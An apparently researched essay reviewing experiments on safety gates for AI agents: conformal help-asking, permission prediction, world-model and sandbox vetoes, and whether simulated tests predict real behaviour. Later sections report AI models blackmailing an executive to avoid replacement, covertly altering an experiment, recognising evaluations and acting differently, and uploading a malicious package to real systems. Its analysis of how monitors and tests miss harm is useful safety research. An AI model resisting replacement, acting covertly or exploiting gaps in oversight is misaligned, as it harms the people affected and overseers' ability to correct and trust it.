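With 19 example cases and an acceptable failure rate of 10 per cent, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest of 19 values is the second largest, so the threshold equals the second-lowest confidence that the model gave to any correct answer. If its lowest two were 0.08 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20. Suppose the model then gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and less than 0.20 to everything else. Both bowls meet the threshold, so the robot asks. If the figures were 0.85 and 0.10, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

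The guarantee follows from ranking all 20 cases by the model's confidence in the correct answer to each. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. KnowNo discards the new case's correct answer only if the case ranks in one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent.

Ren and colleagues used 400 example cases, which took them an hour and a half to label for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. It succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 per cent and a rate of 38 per cent without help. But it asked for help on 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In an office kitchen with a target of 85 per cent, the plan was right 87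 per cent of the time and the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of cases. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not physical failures such as dropping a bowl. With a weaker language model, the planning success rate stayed at 87 per cent, but the rate of asking rose to 86 per cent. This is desirable in a gate, because a poor model takes up more of the supervisor's time instead of causing more errors.

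However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, so it can hold even if an agent fails on every rare, harmful case. The same is true of a high agreement rate. The proof also assumes that the person always picks the right option when asked, and that new cases come from the same source as the examples. An agent that searches for the gate's mistakes, like the one in Road Runner, violates the second assumption.

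### Predicting a user's permission

More recent experiments apply the idea to language-model agents, using a program to predict whether the user would allow, refuse or correct something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025) asked 205 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number with a travel tool. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and those of similar people. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, 2025) gave a model a short statement of each user's views on privacy and had it decide on phone apps' requests for data such as location and contacts.

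Other experiments concern oversight while an agent is working. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent and trained models to predict at which steps they would intervene. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's approvals and denials. *TellOnce* (2026) includes a simulated user that predicts when a researcher would correct a coding agent.

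In the table, a miss is a case where the user would have refused or stepped in but the program did not. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the papers.

| Experiment | Cases | Agreement with user | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, data sharing | 7,563 | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| Groschupp and colleagues, phone permissions | 14,682 | 70% | 19% | 43% |
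| Guo and colleagues, web browsing | 251 | 85% | 78% | 4% |
| Shukla and colleagues, cautious developer | 11 | 82% | 0 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
| *TellOnce*, corrections | 790 | 95% | 5% | 6% |

Two programs each agree with the user 85 per cent of the time, but one misses 15 per cent of refusals and the other misses 78 per cent of interventions. The second is Guo and colleagues' best model, and its reported scores imply that it caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. A program that never asked the user would have been just as accurate, because the false alarms equalled the correct catches in number. Sixteen people who used a browsing agent with such a model still rated the agent 37 per cent higher on average than an earlier version, so users may like a safeguard that would protect them poorly.

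Wu and colleagues' result is more impressive, because always granting permission would have agreed with the users only 69 per cent of the time. They made the task easier by excluding undecided answers and counting only "always" or "never". If the program decides only the quarter of cases in which it is most confident and leaves the rest to the user, its accuracy rises to 94 per cent. People disagreed least about things like music and hobbies, and most about account credentials, driving licences and passports. Learning from similar users is therefore least reliable for these credentials and documents, which could do the most damage.

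In the coding experiment, the agent missed none of the actions that needed a check-in, but there were only four, too few to rule out a true miss rate of 50 per cent. The developers were invented, and a language model decided which actions needed a check-in. For a permissive developer who wanted no check-ins, the agent still checked in on 4 of 11 actions. The comparison with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, is still informative. Shukla and colleagues wrote the cautious developer's rules into its instruction file, but Claude Code caught only two of the four actions, even though the file required it to raise the other two for review.

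*TellOnce* has the lowest error rates among the larger tests, but its simulated user works from a profile of the researcher's preferences and reviews what the agent has already done. It also identified the researcher's actual objection in only about two-thirds of the cases that needed a correction, and a gate that blocks an action for the wrong reason may let through the next one the researcher would object to.

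All these figures measure agreement with the user, who may be wrong. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that an app clearly didn't need to make, and users refused them only 55 per cent of the time, so a program that predicted those users perfectly would have granted nearly half. The model they tested refused about 87 per cent. When it was stricter than the user and explained why, the user switched to its decision 60 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the time when it was more permissive.

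## Experiments in which agents' actions are simulated before they run

A program that learns a user's decisions also learns the user's mistakes. A simulation gate avoids this by allowing or blocking each action based on its simulated effects. During 2026, several teams built such gates for language-model agents and reported large gains in safety. Other researchers then tested where the gains came from, and their results were less encouraging.

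### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose the clinic's agent has to give a contractor some appointment lists and proposes to make the lists' folder readable by anyone with the link. The harness holds the command and sends it to a world model, along with a description of the folder and the clinic's policies. The world model predicts that patients' names and phone numbers will become public. A rule compares this prediction with the policies and finds a violation. The harness can then refuse the command, or return it with an explanation so the agent can revise it, for instance by giving access only to the contractor's account. The revised command goes through the same check before it runs.

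World models for these agents usually produce text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, define one as a function of the current state s and a candidate action a:

M(s, a) = a text describing the state that follows

The predicted text may describe the whole new state or only the changes. Predicting changes suits web pages, where a click may alter a few words out of thousands. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99 per cent for models trained on well-structured text games, though small errors can add up over a long sequence of steps.

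The designer has to decide whether a prediction is advice, which the agent can ignore or misunderstand, or a veto, where the harness holds the action until the predicted risk is low enough. The designer must also choose between predicting an outcome and producing it in a sandbox. A sandbox shows what the command really does to a copy of the folder, while a world model may get even that wrong. But a world model doesn't need a copy of the clinic's systems, and it can give at least a rough prediction of effects that a sandbox can't reproduce.

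### The developers' results

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their main example, an agent upgrades the computer's own copy of Python to get a software project running. The project runs, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system. A gate that checked only the current screen would probably allow the upgrade.

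SafePred uses a large language model as its world model. The model receives the proposed action, the screen's contents, the task, the plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the action would violate. A formula turns the violations into a risk score, and the action runs if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

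The first test used 100 of the tasks in OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate computers. The agent complied with the policies in 99 per cent of them, up from 87 per cent, and completed 35 per cent, up from 22 per cent. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. The gate nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and roughly tripled the running time.

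HarmonyGuard, an earlier gate that judges actions without predicting their effects, achieved much of the same gain in compliance, reaching 93 per cent on OS-Harm and 92.9 per cent on WASP. SafePred's advantage over HarmonyGuard was clearer in task completion.

The reason for predicting outcomes is to catch delayed harm, but the evidence on delayed harm comes from only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks. The agent complied in 41 of them without a gate and in all 44 with SafePred, a difference that could be due to chance. It also complied in all 44 with a general safety instruction in its prompt, but then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35 per cent of these tasks with SafePred, but that figure is for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a gate.

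Consulting a large language model before every action is slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replaced it with a small network that updates a running summary of the agent's actions and takes about 25 milliseconds per check. It is meant to catch harm that builds up gradually, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and uses it to estimate the chance h that the action is itself harmful and the chance that the whole sequence is heading towards harm. It tracks the second estimate with a long-running average m and a recent average n, and combines all three:

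risk = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃n)

The w's are weights. If all three are 1 and the estimates are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79, so several moderate estimates can together stop an action that none of them would stop alone. The thresholds come from applying the conformal method that KnowNo uses to the highest risk score from each run in a set of harmless runs.

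On new runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3 per cent of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 3.7 per cent of harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with 26 of 27 harmful runs and 1 of 27 harmless runs, a sample so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16 per cent. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it caught 74 to 77 per cent of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 9.8 to 29.4 per cent of harmless ones. A clinic's records would differ from the training data just as much as these benchmarks do, so the conformal guarantee would not cover them.

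Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred in the DreamGuard comparison, where it caught only 14.7 to 37.5 per cent of harmful runs on the four benchmarks. These figures are far below 97.6 per cent compliance, but they measure detection in recorded runs, where no agent could revise its plan after a warning. SafePred also depends heavily on well-written policies, and researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's system. Even so, this is the only retest of SafePred here by people who did not build it.

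Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a language model called VANGUARD to write a short forecast of what the agent will do next and then use the forecast to judge whether the agent's course is safe. During training, each forecast earned a reward of

(1 − λ) · similarity to what happened + λ · usefulness for reaching the right verdict

where λ sets the balance. On four benchmarks, the average rate at which attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded fell from 39.7 per cent without a guard to 7.1 per cent with VANGUARD. The average for six other guards was 23 per cent. More than half of the improvement over no guard came from one benchmark, LPS-Bench, where the rate fell from 84.2 to 7.5 per cent. The agent completed 66 of 97 harmless tasks with or without VANGUARD.

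The choice of λ mattered a lot. At 0.5, the value used for these results, the average rate on three of the benchmarks was 7.2 per cent. At 0.75 it fell to 3.4 per cent, but the agent completed only 45 of the 97 harmless tasks. Setting λ to zero, which rewards forecasts only for accuracy, produced a worse guard on both measures.

A different design limits the agent's options before it chooses. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places a gate on the server that supplies an agent with tools. A world model predicts the state after each tool call and classes it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available tool could cause a disaster. The server removes such tools from the list that the agent sees next, and blocks the current call if it would lead directly to an unsafe state. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access would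 have switched off a firewall to keep its connection open. Without that tool, it configures a single port instead. This design suits actions like the clinic's changes to access rights, which do little harm themselves but let the agent do more afterwards.

### The same predictions as advice and as a veto

These developers mostly compared a complete gate with no gate or with rival gates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, instead varied how much authority the prediction had. They gave four language-model agents digital tasks, with rules about which tools, files and information the agent could use, and household tasks in a simulated home, with hazards such as water near a power strip.

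Each agent worked without predictions, then with a prediction tool it could choose to consult (advice), and then with a veto that checked its proposed actions and returned risky ones for revision. The predictor followed SafePred's design, and by default the same language model was both agent and predictor. Each cell below lists the results without predictions, with advice and with a veto, in that order. Adherence and completion on the digital tasks are scores out of 100, and the household figures are percentages of tasks.

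| Agent | Digital: rule adherence | Digital: completion | Household: completed safely | Household: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
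| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

On the digital tasks, the veto improved adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Its effect on completion varied. Gemini completed as much work as before, while GLM's completion fell by more than 8 points.

Advice did much less, lowering adherence for Qwen and GLM and raising it slightly for the other two models. Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen with two other predictors, measuring a new baseline each time. Adherence without predictions was 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in the three comparisons, so scores can vary by about two points even when the gate is unchanged. Advice lowered adherence by 3.4 to 5.9 points in all three, which looks like a real but modest harm. The veto raised it in all three, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other two predictors.

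With a veto, the share of household tasks completed safely rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini but fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent for GLM. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the prediction tool in these tasks, yet its safe completions were 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. Predictions can't have caused that drop, so the scores probably vary by about that much anyway. Gemini's percentages are also consistent with about 94 scored tasks under the veto and 157 without predictions, so part of its gain may come from a different mix of tasks.

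The veto increased average token use on digital tasks 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 per task without predictions to 850,000, and roughly tripled it on household tasks. Advice took about 288,000 tokens per digital task. Every veto check repeats the history and the policies, and every rejected action leads to another proposal and another check. A clinic could use fewer tokens by checking only higher-order actions.

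### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs. The models had to predict whether the next action would be risky, and also whether later ones would be, up to the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks. The measure that matters most for a gate is recall:

recall = risky actions flagged / all risky actions

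A recall of 70 per cent means a missed-harm rate of 30 per cent. Several models combined high accuracy with low recall, so high accuracy, like a high agreement rate, can hide missed harms. Recall also fell sharply for several models after the first action, though it recovered at later steps in some cases. The models often failed to name the policy that the agent would violate. An explanation based on the wrong policy may lead the agent to fix the wrong thing when it revises its action.

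This weakness is partly due to the difficulty of the test. To predict the risk of the sixth action, a model has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime, and a harmless change of plan counts against the model. A gate that checks every action can still stop the harm when the agent attempts the dangerous action. If the agent first copies patient lists to a workspace and later publishes them, the gate needs to catch only the publication. Long-range prediction is essential when the early step does the damage, as with the Python upgrade, or leaves no later action for the gate to stop.

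### A gate that scores well by stopping work

If a veto improves safety because its predictions are good, making them worse should remove the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the digital tasks in five ways. In four, they changed only the feedback the agent received, by removing the explanation, replacing it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbling its key words. In the fifth, they reversed the prediction itself, so that the gate treated risky actions as safe and safe actions as risky.

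With irrelevant explanations, Qwen's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate still used the original risk judgement to decide what to block, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on the content of the predictions. The result shows that a sensible explanation helped Qwen finish its work, and that the veto could protect without one. For Gemini, removing, garbling or replacing the explanation lowered both scores, so at least one agent seems to have used the explanations to find safer actions.

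When the predictions were reversed, Qwen's adherence rose to 90.1, its best score in any condition, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break rules. A clinic that chose a gate by its adherence score alone might therefore pick one whose predictions are reversed.

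Completion scores reveal this failure, but they can miss a milder one, in which a gate blocks the few actions a particular patient needs while the average hardly changes. The false-alarm rate for each type of action would be more informative than either overall score.

### Running the action in a sandbox

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictor with a sandbox. The harness restored a separate copy of the system to the real system's current state, ran the proposed action there and applied the safety checks to the result. For example, if the agent tried to publish a report containing private names, the sandbox would contain the published report with those names. The real system changed only after the action passed the checks.

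| Agent | Adherence: veto from prediction | Adherence: sandbox | Completion: veto from prediction | Completion: sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Using real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised Gemini's adherence by 10 points without reducing the work it completed. Adherence barely changed for Qwen and GLM. All three agents still broke rules, even though the sandbox had shown the actual result of each tested action.

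One reason is that a series of acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. Suppose the clinic's agent copies a list of appointment times to a public calendar and, an hour later, adds the doctors' specialities. Neither entry names a patient, but together they may let a neighbour who saw someone arrive at ten o'clock work out that the person was seeing an oncologist. A sandbox that checks each action separately for forbidden fields would pass both. To catch the combination, someone has to write a safety rule that covers the accumulated state and who could put the pieces together.

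The agent's later decisions can also undo the benefit of a correct warning. In one household run with the predictor, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. It then proposed the same pour. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though its output described the strip as still live. The gate allowed the pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

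Allowing repeated proposals gives a harmful action more chances to pass. If a predictor misses a particular harm 10 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that the harm gets past at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

A harness could require evidence that the reason for the first refusal no longer applies, such as a reading showing that the strip is off. A deterministic sandbox check would at least give the same result for the same action in the same state.

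### Agents that don't use a simulator well

Advice may fail because an agent doesn't ask for it. Agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of runs in the digital tasks and 0 to 16 per cent in the household tasks. When they did consult it in the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action, but at most a fifth of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed. One agent prepared a compliance report, consulted the predictor because the filing was irreversible, received a risk score of zero and submitted the report unchanged. The predictor had missed a violation of an access rule, which the evaluator recorded.

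Better predictions would not necessarily solve this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator that exactly copied the environment, so testing an action showed its true result. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. With the simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

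The models differed greatly in how often they used the simulator. GPT-5 tried it in 21 per cent of tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in 7 per cent. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all tasks and had the largest drop in success rate, from 35 to 27 per cent. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. When Qian and colleagues forced them to simulate before acting, results got even worse.

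These models are now several generations old, and there were exceptions, such as GPT-5, whose success on the frozen lake, where one bad step ends the attempt, rose from 77 to 89 per cent. Still, the newer agents in the tests by Zhao and colleagues had low rates of consultation, which suggests that the problem persists. The main advantage of a veto over advice may be that it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask.

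A simulation is also of limited use if it contains only what the agent already knew. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in a text game about household chores. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four possible actions, and a planning program worked out which was best. The researchers changed only the note attached to each action, which was either empty, the same model's prediction of the result, or the true result.

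| Model | No note | Own prediction | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 93.3% |

The models did read the notes, because attaching predictions to the wrong actions lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. But their own predictions gave them no new information. In one case, Llama stood beside a bin and could see the CD it needed. It correctly scored picking up the CD higher (7.34) than walking to the bin (6.82). Then it predicted that walking to the bin would reveal the CD, and the score for walking rose to 7.47, the highest. Walking there would have done nothing, since Llama was already beside the bin. Overall, Llama described 86 per cent of impossible actions as if they had worked.

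Outside information did help. Predictions written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, while Llama's predictions made Qwen worse.

Self-prediction was more useful over whole games, raising Qwen's success from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, about as much as true results did. But when Qwen acted on a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, it was right only 32 per cent of the time. A note repeating what Qwen had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3 per cent, two-thirds of the gain from self-prediction. Chen and Chen conclude that most of the benefit comes from reminding the agent of what it already knows when it has to choose. They measured success at chores, not safety, but a similar problem applies to a gate. A model that both proposes a deletion and predicts its effects may overlook the allergy note both times.

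### Why the developers' results look better

The positive results and the diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, since on digital tasks both support a veto. They disagree mainly about how much of the benefit comes from prediction and how well that benefit will carry over to new work.

The SafePred tests paired a fairly weak agent, GPT-4o, with a stronger predictor, Qwen3-Max, which resembles giving Llama the predictions from Qwen. With two large models as predictors, compliance on OS-Harm was 98 or 99 per cent. With four others, it was 92 to 94 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without a gate. A company that already uses the best available model as its agent may have no stronger predictor to add.

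A specially trained predictor could supply knowledge that the agent lacks, and JANUS provides the best evidence for this. When Xiong and colleagues removed the forecasts from VANGUARD during use, the average rate of successful attacks and unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per cent, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Some loss was likely because the guard had been trained with forecasts, but a version trained without them did even worse, at 14.9 per cent. Giving the guard a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2 per cent, so more accurate forecasts would probably help a little.

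DreamGuard's internal comparisons support the same conclusion. Without its prediction of the next state, it caught about as many harmful runs on one benchmark, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose models as predictors, not either of these trained systems, so their results don't refute these findings. But neither system's developers shuffled forecasts between actions, as Chen and Chen did, to check whether the guard needs the right forecast or just extra text.

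The clinic could reasonably use a veto on higher-order actions, simulating them in a sandbox where it can copy the system and with a separately trained predictor elsewhere. Before relying on this setup, the clinic should test it on its own records and measure missed harms, false alarms and completed work, because DreamGuard's false-alarm rate rose as much as eightfold on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Effects that a sandbox can't copy

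The clinic can copy files, programs and databases into a sandbox, but not people. Li and colleagues distinguish modelling "social worlds", which are governed by human behaviour, from modelling digital ones such as websites and file systems. Researchers do build simulated users that reply to an agent, but those replies are also predictions, even when the agent's message runs in a sandbox.

A sandbox can confirm the phone number, wording and sending time of a fertility clinic's appointment reminder. It can't show that the patient's mother will see the message on a shared phone, or that the patient will be upset and cancel. It also can't show how a journalist would react to a published report, or whether a colleague would trust a merged record without checking it. A world model may suggest some of these possibilities, but they can't be checked against an executed result before the action is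 taken.

Outside organisations cause a similar difficulty. A pharmacy may offer a test version of its ordering system, but a test order doesn't use up the last box of a drug or lead a pharmacist to phone the doctor. Other people also keep working while the sandbox runs. A receptionist may add an allergy note to a record between the trial deletion and the real one, so the harness would have to check the record again at the moment of deletion.

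For such actions, the gate has to rely on a rule about the action itself or on a person's approval. The clinic can forbid reminders that name the type of treatment, for instance, without predicting who will read them.

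## Experiments on whether simulated behaviour matches real behaviour

A company that tests a whole agent in a simulated clinic before deploying it assumes that the agent will behave the same way in real use. This is a bigger assumption than the company would make if it checked each action before allowing it. The assumption can fail because the simulation lacks something the real clinic has, such as a receptionist who insists that a deletion can't wait. It can also fail in an accurate simulation, if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. A more realistic simulation solves the first problem, but helps with the second only if it removes every sign that it is a test.

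### Invented worlds

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, a method for testing agents without building the tools they would use. A language model read each command from the agent and wrote what the tool would have returned. The researchers then asked people whether the failures found this way were realistic. This made dangerous tools easy to test, but these people judged only whether a failure could happen, not how often it would.

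Newer systems also have a model write the scenarios. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to expand seven human-written scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk into a set of 1,072. In one, an agent handles a building permit. A summary lists every inspection as passed, but the original records show that a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding. GPT-5.4 also played a user who pressed the agent to hurry, and judged the result. The twelve agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1 per cent of runs.

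Two reviewers rated 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, correct labelling and tool design, and 96 per cent of their verdicts were acceptable or better on all three. The reviewers were students with a background in AI, and an official who issues permits might have been stricter. The agents' behaviour was harder to judge. In 160 recorded runs, two people agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether the agent had been unsafe, and GPT-5.4, the automatic judge, agreed with an individual reviewer 78 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 was therefore about as good as a second person, but the right verdict was debatable in perhaps a fifth of the runs.

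When Jia and colleagues raised the limit from four exchanges to ten, the share of 180 scenarios with unsafe behaviour rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. For scenarios about staying reliable over long tasks, it rose from 62.9 to 80 per cent. The clinic's agent would work for months, much longer than these simulations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real workplaces, and they recommend trying agents next in test versions of real applications, then in monitored real work. Their 47.1 per cent figure is useful for comparing agents, but it isn't a forecast, because few real users press an agent to break the rules in every conversation.

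### Recognising a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

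*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found two biases in Needham and colleagues' design. First, the design used the same five questions for every model, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1, and a fixed set can understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. Second, real conversations looked more genuine to judges from every company when a Claude model had written the replies, so part of the score reflected writing style. With questions chosen separately for each model, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on an updated collection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that recognition improves with model size.

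In these experiments someone asks the model to look for a test, whereas an agent at work would have to notice one unprompted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) measured both abilities in GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of runs from every group of standard evaluations and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" revealed many of the tests. Unprompted, the model remarked on being tested in only 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs from the two groups of alignment evaluations and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

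A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. That activity doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses real tasks for comparison, so that researchers can tell whether the task or the surrounding software reveals that it is a test.

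More tests of the same kind can't settle the matter, just as no number of good merges could expose a deceptive agent. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that the problem also arises without deception. An accidental association in training may lead an agent to behave well only when it sees signs of a test, and its test results would not reveal this. Only evidence from outside the tests, such as its behaviour on real records, could expose such an agent.

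### What a model writes about being tested

The best-known evidence that such beliefs matter comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent harming its employer to pursue a goal. In one scenario, an agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. In control versions with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, none of the 16 models did.

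The researchers had removed the honest alternatives and revised the story to make Claude models more likely to misbehave, so the 96 per cent figure does not estimate real misconduct. They also compared runs by what Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning, and the software developer Simon Willison, in his account of the study, quotes the result that the model "would blackmail far more" when it stated that the scenario was real. If that belief caused the difference, tests that a model recognises as tests will understate the danger.

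But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs. They sorted the runs by a statement that the model had itself produced, and something else may have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. Imagine 100 runs, in half of which the model thinks at length. The long runs conclude "test" 80 per cent of the time and end in blackmail 10 per cent of the time, whatever they conclude. The short runs conclude "real" 80 per cent of the time and end in blackmail 70 per cent of the time, again whatever they conclude. The belief has no effect in this example, yet the blackmail rates are

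"real": (10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.7) / 50 = 58 per cent

"test": (40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.7) / 50 = 22 per cent.

The influence could also run the other way, with the model first leaning towards an action and then writing whatever makes it seem reasonable.

A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any difference between runs in which a model wrote that it might be in a test and runs in which it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro was placed in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment it had objected to. It secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, made up of 7 of the 12 in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These samples are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model and was nearly the only one to act covertly,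 so Lynch and colleagues don't rule out a common cause for the suspicion and the covert action. A model might also behave worse when it suspects a test, because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

To find out whether a model's belief that it is being evaluated matters, researchers have to change that belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did so with a model trained to produce a marker in its output when it seemed to be in an evaluation. Adding a line to the model's instructions announcing an evaluation made the marker more common, and a line denying one brought the rate close to zero. A line announcing a deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. These results show that a sentence can change such a belief, but they come only from a model trained to respond to signs of evaluation.

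Steering is a more direct method. Researchers add a pattern v, which they associate with some idea, to the model's internal activity h during a run:

changed activity = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing patterns linked to test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, including work in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. That is real evidence of cause, although a pattern may carry more than the one idea. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered a 20-billion-parameter model with patterns for flattery and found that its test awareness rose about as much as with patterns for scheming. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore be trying to please the people running them.

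### Taking a real system for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated during hacking exercises against fictional companies. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software "believing it was part of a simulation". Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

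By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the model wrote. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. It mistook the security scanners that installed its package for actors in the exercise.

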